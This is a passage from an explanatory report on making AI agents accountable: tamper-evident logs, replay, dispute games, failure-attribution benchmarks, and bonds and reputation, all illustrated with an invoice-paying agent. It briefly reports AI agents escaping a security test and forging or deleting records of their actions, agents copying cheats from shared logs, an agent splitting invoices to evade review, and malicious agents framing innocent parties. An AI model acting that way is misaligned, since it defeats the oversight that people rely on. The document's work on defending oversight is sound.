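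A supported claim can also miss a problem because of how it is worded. Suppose the invoice company claims that a person approved every payment over $5,000 in March. The auditor would find the claim supported even if the agent had split larger invoices into smaller payments to avoid review. The auditor would catch the splitting if the claim covered every invoice over $5,000 instead.

### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

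Agent Flight Recorder combines several of these methods. It links entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, each with its own Merkle tree. It then chains the batches, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of the tree for batch t. The system publishes only the 32-byte value Rₜ and a link to the previous value. Both go on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls.

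Each entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, with batches of 100 entries, publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the speed mainly on synthetic workloads and projected the fees from a test network.

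The invoice agent takes 1,000 steps a day, or 250,000 in a working year. A year's log entries would fill 128 megabytes, and publishing them on the low-cost network would cost about $6. At the agent's usual pace, a batch of 100 steps covers 20 invoices and takes 48 minutes to fill. A thief who took over the harness just before a batch closed could rewrite the records of about $30,000 in payments. Batches of ten steps would reduce that amount to about $3,000 and raise the annual fee to about $57.

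The company may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on someone neutral to hold checkpoints. A company that already has an auditor could email the auditor each checkpoint.

The system explicitly does not aim to keep a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no trace of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

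### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

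Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, because that use isn't on the Act's list.

The Act sets a minimum list of log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. *Article 12* requires these systems to log the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked the result. For all other high-risk systems, the logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, set a different period.

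Article 12 does not require hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second writer. Zhao notes that it also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A provider could therefore comply by keeping a log that nobody outside the company can verify. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the EU discussion site Futurium, argues that an outsider's real question is "can I believe this one without believing you". International and European standards on AI logging are nearly complete and may settle some of the details.

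### Event data recorders in cars

For decades, car makers have built a much narrower kind of log, the event data recorder. It is usually part of the airbag controller, and it continually overwrites a few seconds of data, saving them when it detects a crash. For cars that have one, US rules set a standard list of data, including speed, braking and seat belt use. The rules long required five seconds of pre-crash data. In 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds, because five seconds often missed the start of the events that led to the crash.

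A standard list lets investigators compare cars from different makers, and the short recording reveals little about where people drive. Under a 2015 US law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read them. Crash investigators also have independent evidence, such as skid marks, damage and the other car's recorder.

The invoice agent's log can follow a standard list of what to record, as a car's crash recorder does, but it has to cover a much longer period. A crash triggers the car's recorder immediately, while a supplier may take ten working days to notice a missing payment, and the misread letter that caused it may be months older. The company therefore has to keep the record of every change to a supplier's bank details for as long as it might pay that account, and then for as long as someone could dispute a payment.

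### Privacy, storage and theft

A complete record of what the model read would include invoices, bank details and employees' names. Storage is a smaller problem. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the outside log needed to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the system kept each version.

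*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends keeping sensitive content in the company's own storage and giving outsiders only hashes. However, someone who knows the supplier and date in a simple entry could still recover the amount by hashing every plausible value until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the number stays secret.

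Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with its own key, so that an auditor investigating three payments receives three keys and can't read the rest. The system derives these keys from one key per batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch. Destroying the keys makes the content unreadable without breaking the hash chain, which may help when the law requires deletion, though Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. If the company loses the content by accident, the hashes still prove that an entry existed, but the company can't recover the content from them.

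Brömme also suggests timing checkpoints by risk. Payments, approvals and permission changes would get checkpoints immediately, while routine messages would wait for a periodic batch. This reduces overhead, but the designer has to guess in advance which events will matter, and an important one, such as a letter about a new bank account, may look routine when it arrives.

Detailed logs are also targets for people and programs that try to read or change them. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that some agents had tried to forge, edit or delete records of their actions. An outside checkpoint would have exposed later changes to any entry it covered, though it would not have prevented the attack.

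The invoice company should therefore let the harness add entries but not change or delete them, and keep passwords and bank keys out of the log. The agents should not be able to read the full log, because it would show them which payments had escaped review, and Vaid's agents copied cheats from shared records. Entries that may matter for decades need new signatures before the old signature method becomes unsafe.

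## Deciding what went wrong and who was responsible

A good log shows what happened, but people can still disagree about what to conclude from it. Suppose the model copies the footer number from the supplier's letter into the supplier file, and the clerk who should phone the supplier about the change skips the call. Over ten working days, $30,000 goes to the sister company, which spends it. The company now has three questions to answer:

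- Did anyone break a rule? The clerk did. The model may not have, because the company allowed it to edit the file and had no rule about letters with two account numbers.
- What caused the loss? Both the misreading and the missing call did, since correcting either one would have prevented it.
- Who should answer for it? It could be the clerk, the manager who gave the clerk 60 calls to make that day, or the company that designed the process.

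Whoever broke a rule, whoever caused the harm and whoever should answer for it are often different parties. A clerk who skips a required call to confirm a number has broken a rule, but harms nobody if the number was correct. A bank can help cause a loss without breaking any rule by carrying out a well-formed request. Software can often establish whether someone broke a precise rule, and sometimes what caused a harm, but people have to decide who should answer for it.

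### Witnesses that replay the log

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, showed how computers whose owners don't trust one another can catch rule-breaking and prove it to others. Each computer in the network, called a node, takes part in three kinds of check:

1. Each node signs the messages it sends and logs everything it sends and receives in a hash chain. Each message and acknowledgement carries a signed hash of the sender's log, so the sender can't later change or remove an entry without contradicting its own signature.
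2. Each node has a few witnesses, which are other nodes that collect these signed hashes and regularly request the log. If two hashes don't fit on one chain, the node has kept two versions of its log.
3. The witnesses run a reference copy of the node's software, which defines correct behaviour, and feed it the inputs from the log. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, the witnesses have proof of a fault that any other node can check.

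For example, a server with ten units of storage might promise eight to one customer and five to another. Each promise looks fine to the customer who receives it. A witness that replays the log finds that the server promised thirteen units, and the server's own signatures prove it.

PeerReview calls a node "exposed" when there is proof that it misbehaved and "suspected" when it fails to answer a message or a request for its log. A silent node may only have a slow connection, so PeerReview drops the suspicion once the node answers. A node that followed the rules can always refute an accusation, because its log will replay correctly.

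These guarantees depend on signatures that nobody can forge, messages that eventually arrive, and at least one correct node in every group made up of a node and its witnesses. Catching every detectable fault makes message traffic grow with the square of the number of nodes, which limits PeerReview to a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows much larger networks.

Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish the letter of a rule from its spirit. If a storage network's rules let members contribute nothing, replay can't expose freeloaders, because they have broken no rule. Replay also can't verify information from outside the system, such as a weather station's report of a gale or a supplier's account number.

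### Why a language model is hard to replay

PeerReview requires software to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A harness can meet this requirement, but a language model usually doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers from commercial model services still vary even when developers turn off the model's deliberate randomness by setting its temperature to zero.

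The main reason, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from that work, is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, and the order affects rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a model, a tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word builds on that word.

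According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites one experiment that achieved exact repetition on fixed types of processor, and another in which rerunning a model with fixed settings reproduced over 98% of its output. Even at that rate, the output that differs could include a digit of an account number.

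Hosted models also change. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agents, treats rerunning a request next month as a new experiment. The information available to the agent changes too. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may reach the same decision after consulting different information, and that a tool with new data "answers a different question". If the invoice agent now reads a corrected supplier file, its good behaviour proves nothing about the original mistake.

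One remedy is to treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and replay only the software around it. This can show that the software ignored a spending limit, but not why the model asked for the payment. Investigators who want to test the model itself can use *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which reports how often a rerun takes the same actions as the original. The paper notes that a model replays exactly when it runs on a local machine and handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

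Even an exact replay reveals less about a model than about ordinary software. PeerReview compares a node with a program that defines correct behaviour, but no such program exists for reading suppliers' letters. If the model misread a letter, a second copy will misread it in the same way. The matching outputs show that the provider ran the model it said it ran, but they don't show that the account number was right.

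### Halving a dispute until one step remains

Witnesses in PeerReview rerun everything, which can take a lot of computation. A dispute game lets a referee settle a disagreement about a long computation by checking a single step.

Suppose the company and a supplier disagree about the balance after 1,024 invoices. They compare their running balances after invoice 512. If these match, the disagreement arose in the second half, otherwise in the first. They keep halving the disputed part, and after ten rounds they find one invoice they entered differently. A referee needs to look only at that entry.

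The method takes log₂ n rounds for n steps, rounded up, so 20 rounds are enough for a million steps. *Verde* (2025) traces the method to work by Canetti and colleagues on refereed delegation, in which a client gives a computation to several parties and a referee resolves their disagreements.

Its main use today is in optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and post the results there. The blockchain accepts a result unless someone challenges it in time. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, publishing hashes of its state at each midpoint, until one step is left. A program on the blockchain then carries out that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit. The blockchain does little computation as long as people rarely cheat, because it never reruns a result that nobody disputes.

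The result is safe only if three assumptions hold:

- **At least one honest watcher checks the result.** The watcher must recompute it and be able to pay for a challenge. *Dave* (2024) adds that an attacker could use many false identities to submit false claims until an honest watcher runs out of computing power. "One honest player" therefore has to mean enough resources to defend the correct result, and one honest person may not have them.
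- **The data are available.** A watcher can't recompute a result from transactions it has never seen. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for transactions between agents, doesn't open the halving game for a large block until a check shows that its data are available.
- **The challenge window is long enough.** An attacker may be able to keep an honest party's moves off the blockchain for a while. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the major optimistic rollups allow about seven days for this reason, although a longer window also delays every honest result.

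If the invoice company held each payment for a week, about $1.5 million in payments would be on hold at any time. A dispute game would be better suited to checking the company's monthly accounts, where a week's delay matters less.

Neural networks complicate the game because, as *TAO* (2025) explains, existing referees can't step through the programs that run on graphics processors, and different processors round differently, so two honest parties may get different results. TAO narrows the dispute to one mathematical operation and allows a calculated margin of error. If that margin is too loose to be useful, a committee votes. Verde instead fixes the order of the additions so that honest parties get identical results. Both methods can establish what a model computed, but not whether its answer was right.

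### Naming the agent and the step

When an AI agent fails, somebody usually has to search a long log to find where it went wrong. Researchers have tried giving that job to language models. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, a human labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

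*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. At that rate, a company with several agents would blame the wrong one nearly half the time.

Scores have risen since. *DCFA* (2026) combines a map of how steps depend on each other with questions about what would have happened otherwise. It improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods, but its developers warn that it may still fail on very long logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% accuracy for agents and 52.7% for steps.

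DeFA first has a model map which earlier results each step used. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. An agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly traced the failure to step 16.

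Only part of the increase since 2025 is due to DeFA's design. When Deng and colleagues ran the original 2025 methods with newer models, the best of them identified the right step in up to 37.5% of runs. Du and Chen got 33.7% by running one of those methods with Qwen2.5-72B, which isn't a new model, so differences in set-up probably matter too. DeFA still beat the best competing method by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points when both used the same model.

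A single label can also misdescribe a failure. Wang and colleagues report that in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one hand-built team of agents, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels don't include the harness as a possible cause.

### What high scores can hide

DeFA did even better on 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, identifying the responsible agent in 85.4% of cases and the faulty step in 80.3%. Researchers planted the errors in that benchmark, so the right answers are clear, but the planting may have left traces in the logs.

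In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such traces in one part of Who&When Pro, a set of 311 logs from an agent that plays text games. Planting an error caused the agent's written reasoning to stop after the faulty step. A rule that ignores the wording and always blames the last step with any reasoning was right in 99.7% of these logs. A simple word-counting program that looked at each step separately found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8%.

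Xu and Gao then trained two small models on these labels. Both scored at least 99.7%, but adding reasoning after the faulty step lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points. The models had learned to use the point where the reasoning stopped as a cue. Models without this training lost at most nine points from the same change, so they had mostly not relied on that cue.

Two other benchmarks had different weaknesses. On AFTraj, the word-counting program and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors, but the program found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. On Aegis, blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When credit required naming the exact set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

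DeFA was not trained on the labels, so these findings don't show that it used such traces. But they do make its 52.7% on Who&When a better guide to real failures than its 80.3% on planted ones. At 52.7%, the method can help an engineer choose where to start looking, but it is much too unreliable for deciding whether a clerk loses a job or a vendor pays $30,000.

### How Audita assigns responsibility

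Du and Chen designed Audita for cases where the parties have a reason to lie. It addresses two weaknesses of the methods above, which rely on the log being accurate and usually identify a single culprit. They tested it on AI agents and simulated robots.

Each message in Audita contains its author, content, intended effect, and signature, along with references to the earlier messages it acts on. Recipients sign receipts, and the system regularly seals the whole record under a Merkle root. The operator defines the harm as a condition that the record can show to be true, such as "money reached an account that doesn't belong to the supplier". Audita then works in three stages.

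First, it discards every action that had no part in causing the harm. For example, if a second agent also tried to pay the wrong account but the harness blocked its request, that request did not contribute to the loss.

Next, it grades the remaining actions and omissions by asking what would have prevented the harm:

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a minimal set of actions or omissions whose change would have prevented the harm. W is a set of other events that the test must keep as they actually happened, and the bars mean the number of items in each set. Each party receives the highest grade of any X that includes one of its actions or omissions.

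Suppose the harness releases a held payment if either of two agents approves it, and both approve a payment to the wrong account. Changing only one approval would not stop the payment, because the other is enough to release it. Changing both would stop it, so X contains both approvals, W is empty, and each agent's responsibility is 1 / (2 + 0), or one half. A method that removes one action at a time would assign no responsibility to either agent.

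W matters when there is a backup. Suppose agent A makes the bad payment, and agent B would have made it if A had not. Removing only A's payment doesn't prevent the loss, because B then makes the payment instead. If the test also holds B to what it actually did, which was nothing, removing A's payment prevents the loss. X then contains one item, A's payment, and W contains one item, B's inaction, so A's responsibility is also one half.

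Finally, Audita reruns the events with the supposed cause changed. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.

The grades are not shares of the blame, and they need not add up to one. Where two mistakes were both necessary, as with the misread letter and the missing call, each gets a grade of 1. Audita therefore also checks whether each party broke a duty that the operator had registered beforehand. It finds a party culpable only if that party broke a duty and has a grade above zero. For the $30,000 loss, the result might be:

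| Party | What happened | Broke a duty? | Grade | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | It stored the footer number | No | 1 | Involved but not culpable |
| Clerk | The clerk did not phone the supplier | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Harness | It sent the payments as instructed | No | 1 | Involved, but only passed on instructions |
| Second agent | It skipped a required check, and the harness blocked its payment | Yes | 0 | Broke a duty but did not cause the loss |

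If the company had registered a duty to stop at any letter with two account numbers, the agent would also be culpable. In one of Du and Chen's tests, changing only the registered duties changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases, although the causes stayed the same. Whoever writes the duties therefore strongly influences who is found culpable.

### What Audita can guarantee

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system exactly, the parties influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. The guarantees do not depend on holders of valid keys behaving well.

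Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a party culpable if it kept all its duties. This matters because an insider can make an innocent party a real cause of harm. For example, a malicious agent could choose to send a bad payment only if it receives a routine message from the clerk, and cite that message as its reason. Without the clerk's message there would have been no bad payment, so the clerk's grade is 1. But the clerk broke no duty and so is not culpable. Audita can also rerun the events with a well-behaved version of the malicious agent. The clerk's message then no longer leads to any harm, which shows that the malicious agent created the connection.

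Another theorem shows that deleting evidence can create doubt about a guilty party, but can't make that party look innocent without leaving a visible gap. If someone deletes one of the two approvals in the earlier example, the agent whose approval remains might have been the only cause or one of two. Audita therefore reports that agent's responsibility as a range from one half to 1 and names the author of the missing message.

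A further theorem shows that no auditor who has only the record can apply a standard that both clears every agent that followed its rules and catches every wrong output that causes harm. If an agent follows all its rules but honestly misreads a smudged account number and causes harm, the standard would have to both clear and condemn it. To catch all such errors, the auditor would have to know the right account number, and if the company had known that in time, it could have prevented the error.

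### Audita's results

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, with planted faults. They measured each method's error as the distance between its grades and the true ones. The version of Audita that doesn't need the correct answers had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for the best competing method, which uses Shapley values from game theory to divide credit. The Shapley method beat Audita when the agents ran on the weakest of the three models tested.

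In 138 of the 145 failures, an agent that made a mistake shared responsibility with the agent that had a duty to combine the answers properly. A judge that blames only one agent must get these cases partly wrong. But the "true" grades follow Audita's own definition of responsibility, so the comparison also favors Audita for using that definition.

The same caution applies to a second test, which used simulated factory accidents with structures mostly drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was zero, which shows that the software applies the definition correctly but not that a court would accept the definition.

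In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, Audita never blamed anyone. The language-model judges blamed someone every time, even though the instructions allowed "none" as an answer. When an unsigned log contained forged entries, Audita's method blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but forgeries had no effect on the signed record.

Audita is less useful when any of its assumptions fails. If the company uses a hosted model, Audita can report only the probability that a change would have prevented the harm. On the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun, it identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, no better than ordinary judges. The calculation time also doubles with each additional possible cause. Fourteen causes took about a minute, so 20 would take over an hour.

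Messages outside the recorded channel cause a different problem. If the manager stopped the clerk in the corridor and said to skip the calls, Audita would find the clerk culpable and leave the manager out of its analysis. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between simulated machines off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't shift it onto anyone else. The clerk might still say that blame had been shifted, because people judge the same omission differently when a manager ordered it.

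### What people still have to decide

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and someone has to decide what was reasonable. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a phone call costs $5 in staff time, and one account change in 200 would otherwise lead to a $30,000 loss, the call prevents an expected loss of $150. Skipping it looks negligent.

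But at ten minutes each, the clerk's 60 calls would have taken ten hours, and the workday is eight. Under the same formula, the company might then be negligent for not assigning a second clerk. People have to choose which precaution to examine and estimate P from a small number of past errors. They also have to decide whether to expect the model to perform as well as a careful clerk, a typical model, or the best model on sale.

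A log can't settle every question of fairness. Zhao notes that even a complete record doesn't show what an approver understood or intended. A clerk who approved a payment after reading a misleading summary leaves the same record as one who didn't read it. Assigning blame may also make it harder to learn from an accident. Du and Chen mention CAST, a method investigators use to find out how and why an accident happened, deliberately without assigning blame. They suggest that one record could serve both purposes. The company may still want to keep the two inquiries separate, since staff who fear punishment are less likely to volunteer that a manager told them to skip the calls.

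Some disputes can't be settled by having a referee recompute a step. *Accord* (2026) describes a system in which human jurors vote on these disputes. In its example, a client says a freelance developer never delivered the work, and three jurors decide who gets the 2,000 digital dollars held for the job. Either side has 72 hours to appeal. The system relies on whoever files the dispute to ask the right question, and on honest jurors to control most of the voting power. Because an attacker could buy enough votes to decide the outcome, *Accord* advises against using the system for sums larger than a successful attack would cost.

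The invoice company can make appeals workable by preparing for them. A clerk or vendor who contests a finding needs the relevant log entries, the list of duties in force at the time, and a reviewer who took no part in the original decision. They may also need to rerun the same version of the model, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. The company's contract should therefore require the developer to keep each version available until the time for appeals has passed.

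## Bonds, penalties and liability

Finding out who cheated does little to prevent cheating if it was worth the risk anyway. Suppose one of the invoice company's suppliers uses its own agent to send bills, and this agent could charge $1,500 for work the supplier never did. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed such choices as a calculation. Cheating does not pay if

p × L > g

Here p is the probability that someone catches and punishes the cheat, L is everything the cheat then loses, and g is the gain. If the company audits 5% of invoices, and an audit always exposes a false one, the supplier must stand to lose more than $1,500 / 0.05, or $30,000. Repaying the $1,500 counts towards that sum.

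To be sure of collecting, the company could ask each supplier to deposit $30,000 in advance. Locking up that amount for 30 days costs an honest supplier about $123 if its money could otherwise earn 5% a year. Better detection reduces the deposit, but audits cost money too. With 50 suppliers, $5 of staff time per audit and 21 working days in the month, the costs are:

| Share of invoices audited | Loss needed to deter a $1,500 fraud | Monthly cost of all 50 deposits | Monthly cost of audits |
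|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | $6,164 | $1,050 |
| 20% | $7,500 | $1,541 | $4,200 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $616 | $10,500 |
| 100% | $1,500 | $308 | $21,000 |

Auditing 20% is the cheapest of these options overall. The suppliers pay for the deposits but will probably pass the cost on in their prices.

A deposit that deters one false invoice may not deter 20. Suppose the supplier can lose only its $30,000 deposit and sends 20 false invoices before any audit takes place. It gains $30,000, and the chance that at least one invoice is audited is 64%, so its expected loss is only about $19,200. The company has to base the deposit on the total a supplier could take before an audit, or delay payment until the audits are done.

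### Stakes and slashing

A stake is a deposit that its owner forfeits for proven misbehaviour, and slashing means taking some or all of it. Ethereum relies on stakes to keep its records consistent. Its validators, the operators who confirm transactions, each deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator signs two different blocks of transactions for the same time slot, the network's software takes part of the deposit. The two signatures prove the violation, so nobody has to judge the validator's intentions.

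Few business disputes come with such clear proof. Software could automatically slash the bond of a supplier that signed two invoices for the same delivery, but a person would have to decide whether a consultant's advice was worth $1,500.

Even a valid proof can lead to a penalty for an honest mistake. Ethereum validators have lost deposits because their operators ran the same key on two machines, often with one meant as a backup. Audits can also be wrong. If the company audits 5% of invoices and wrongly condemns 2% of the honest ones it audits, an honest supplier has a 0.1% chance of losing its $30,000 on each invoice. The expected loss of $30 is 40% of the profit on a $1,500 invoice with a 5% margin.

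Wrongful slashing also weakens deterrence, because honesty no longer protects the deposit. If q is the chance that an honest party loses its stake, the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > g

With q at 0.1%, the required loss rises only from $30,000 to about $30,600. But if audits failed honest and false invoices equally often, p would equal q and no stake would deter anyone.

The company should freeze a disputed stake until the supplier has had time to appeal. It should keep no more of the forfeited money than it lost, since keeping more would give it a reason to make false accusations.

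### Escrow and the agent registries

Escrow puts the payment itself at risk. The buyer gives the money to a third party, which releases it when the seller has done the work. Two proposed standards for applications on Ethereum, ERC-8183 and ERC-8004, would let agents use escrow and look up one another's records.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a job that moves through four states. It is "open" until the client deposits the money, "funded" until the provider submits the work, and "submitted" until an evaluator accepts or rejects it. The job then reaches a final state, and the money goes to the provider if the work was accepted or back to the client if it was rejected. Only the evaluator can mark a job as completed. If the job expires first, the client gets a refund.

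A supplier that delivers nothing then gains nothing, unless it can deceive or bribe the evaluator. CryptoSlate notes that ERC-8183 alone does not solve the problem of trusting evaluators or settling disputes. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggests that evaluators post stakes too, and that software assign evaluators partly at random so that clients can't choose a friendly one. For the stakes to deter bribery, an evaluator's expected loss has to exceed the bribe.

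*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries, which identify agents, collect clients' feedback and record independent checks of agents' work. A validator with a stake could check a job by repeating it, or hardware could prove which program it ran. The standard leaves penalties to whoever runs the checks. One developer's system, described in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, holds the client's payment in escrow and the worker's deposit as a stake. Anyone can challenge the result in a dispute game like those of optimistic rollups. Each round divides the computation into eight parts instead of two, so a dispute over four billion steps takes 11 rounds. The winner takes the loser's deposit.

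Both published standards are marked as drafts, but people already use the software. According to RNWY, a company that sells trust scores for agents, ERC-8004 has been running on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026. Giri says that auditors have reviewed the identity and reputation programs, but that the registry for independent checks was still under revision in spring 2026.

Registrations greatly outnumber working agents. ASPERN, a monitoring site, counts 941,317 registrations under ERC-8004, of which only 22% have a readable description of the agent. It lists 703,467 distinct owners, but one person can control many blockchain addresses. The site also counts 412,718 jobs between agents on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, and about $1 million in total payments between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average payment was about $2.40. The site does not report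 how many of these jobs used ERC-8183. So far, there is little evidence of how these arrangements would work for $1,500 invoices.

### A $376,000 deposit for a $100,000 job

Stakes become a serious burden when the possible gain is large. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, calculate the stakes for a proposed marketplace in which agents from different owners work together. Their system slashes only a third of the stake for a violation, so the stake must satisfy

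stake > gain / (probability of detection × share slashed)

If an agent could steal the full value of a $100,000 job, with an 80.5% chance of detection, the stake comes to about $376,000.

The 80.5% detection rate assumes three AI checkers, each with a 50% chance of noticing a subtly wrong result and a 12% chance of colluding with the cheat. Three honest checkers detect the problem 87.5% of the time, and two detect it 75% of the time. If two or three collude, they outvote any honest checker and detection falls to zero. The calculation also assumes that honest checkers notice problems independently. If they all notice the same ones, detection falls to 48% and the stake rises to about $631,000. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the stake because these inputs are so uncertain.

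An honest operator gets the stake back, so locking up $376,000 for a day costs only about $52 at an annual rate of 5%, or $103 at 10%. The bigger obstacle is having the money to lock up, so a firm with $50,000 in the bank can't take the job, however honest it is. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their stakes may concentrate work among well-funded operators, but they did not measure how many others would drop out.

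Much of this capital does not help deter a first offence. Slashing a third of a $376,000 stake costs the cheat about $124,000, the same as slashing all of a $124,000 stake. The larger stake helps mainly because the cheat still has something to lose after the first violation.

Ruan and Zhang also suggest that small operators pool their stakes. This makes the job affordable but spreads the penalty. An operator that contributed a tenth of the pool would expect to lose only $10,000 by stealing $100,000, so the other members would have to watch it closely.

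A better approach is to reduce what an agent can take. If one task gives access to only a quarter of the job's value, the required stake falls to about $94,000. The client could do this by paying in stages and checking each one. Checking is needed whatever the size of the stake, because a stake doesn't deter theft that nobody can detect.

### Reputation and the option to start again

A supplier that cheats may also lose future customers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find when this risk is enough to keep an agent honest. In the model, an agent with better ratings and a longer record attracts more business. In each period, it either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it. After stealing, it continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

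Suppose an agent handles $100,000 a year, earns a 6% fee, and could steal 70% of the money. It values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If its business stays the same, future honest work is worth $6,000 / (1 − 0.9), or $60,000, while stealing brings in $70,000. These figures leave out whatever the agent earns if it starts again after stealing. If a better reputation doubles its business, honest work is worth $120,000 and stealing brings in $140,000. The advantage of stealing grows from $10,000 to $20,000, so the most trusted agent has the most to gain by stealing.

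With θ as the share an agent can steal, f as its fee, and β as today's value of a dollar in the next period, temptation grows with reputation when

θ × (1 − β) > f

This simple form applies when there is no stake and reputation changes very slowly. If the same agent values next year's dollar at 95 cents, honest work is worth $120,000 and stealing still brings in $70,000. More business then makes honesty more attractive. A good reputation is most dangerous when an agent is short-lived or its owner plans to leave the market soon.

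A stake can help deter theft. Suppose the earlier agent, which values next year's dollar at 90 cents, has to deposit $20,000 at a cost of 3% a year. Honest work is now worth $54,000, and stealing is worth $50,000 after the agent loses its stake. But the stake fails to protect against theft if the owner can easily start again under a new identity. If that identity quickly attracts a fifth of the old business, even honest work under the new name adds about $9,700 to the value of stealing, for a total of $59,700. Stealing again under each new name could bring in more.

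Reputation therefore deters an agent from cheating only if the agent loses something by abandoning its identity. A marketplace can charge for registration, verify who owns each agent, or give newcomers only small jobs, but each measure also burdens honest newcomers. The marketplace should also prevent a known cheat from keeping the value of its old record. In most of the cases that Gatta and colleagues solved numerically, cheating benefited the agent in fewer situations when it had to start from nothing than when it kept its identity with a lower rating.

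Agents with accounts on several blockchains can also try to drop only the account with the bad record. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking such accounts, would attach penalties to the agent's main identity, so they would remain after the owner removed the account. An owner might still escape the penalties by creating an unrelated main identity.

### When a larger stake backfires

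Stakes also make honest work less profitable, because the staked money could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose an agent handling $100,000 a year earns a 10% fee, could steal 99% of the funds it handles, and values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. The table again leaves out earnings after a restart.

| Stake | Annual cost of locked capital | Value of honest work | Value of stealing | Advantage of honesty |
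|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $200,000 | $99,000 | $101,000 |
| $50,000 | 2.5% | $175,000 | $49,000 | $126,000 |
| $50,000 | 7.5% | $125,000 | $49,000 | $76,000 |

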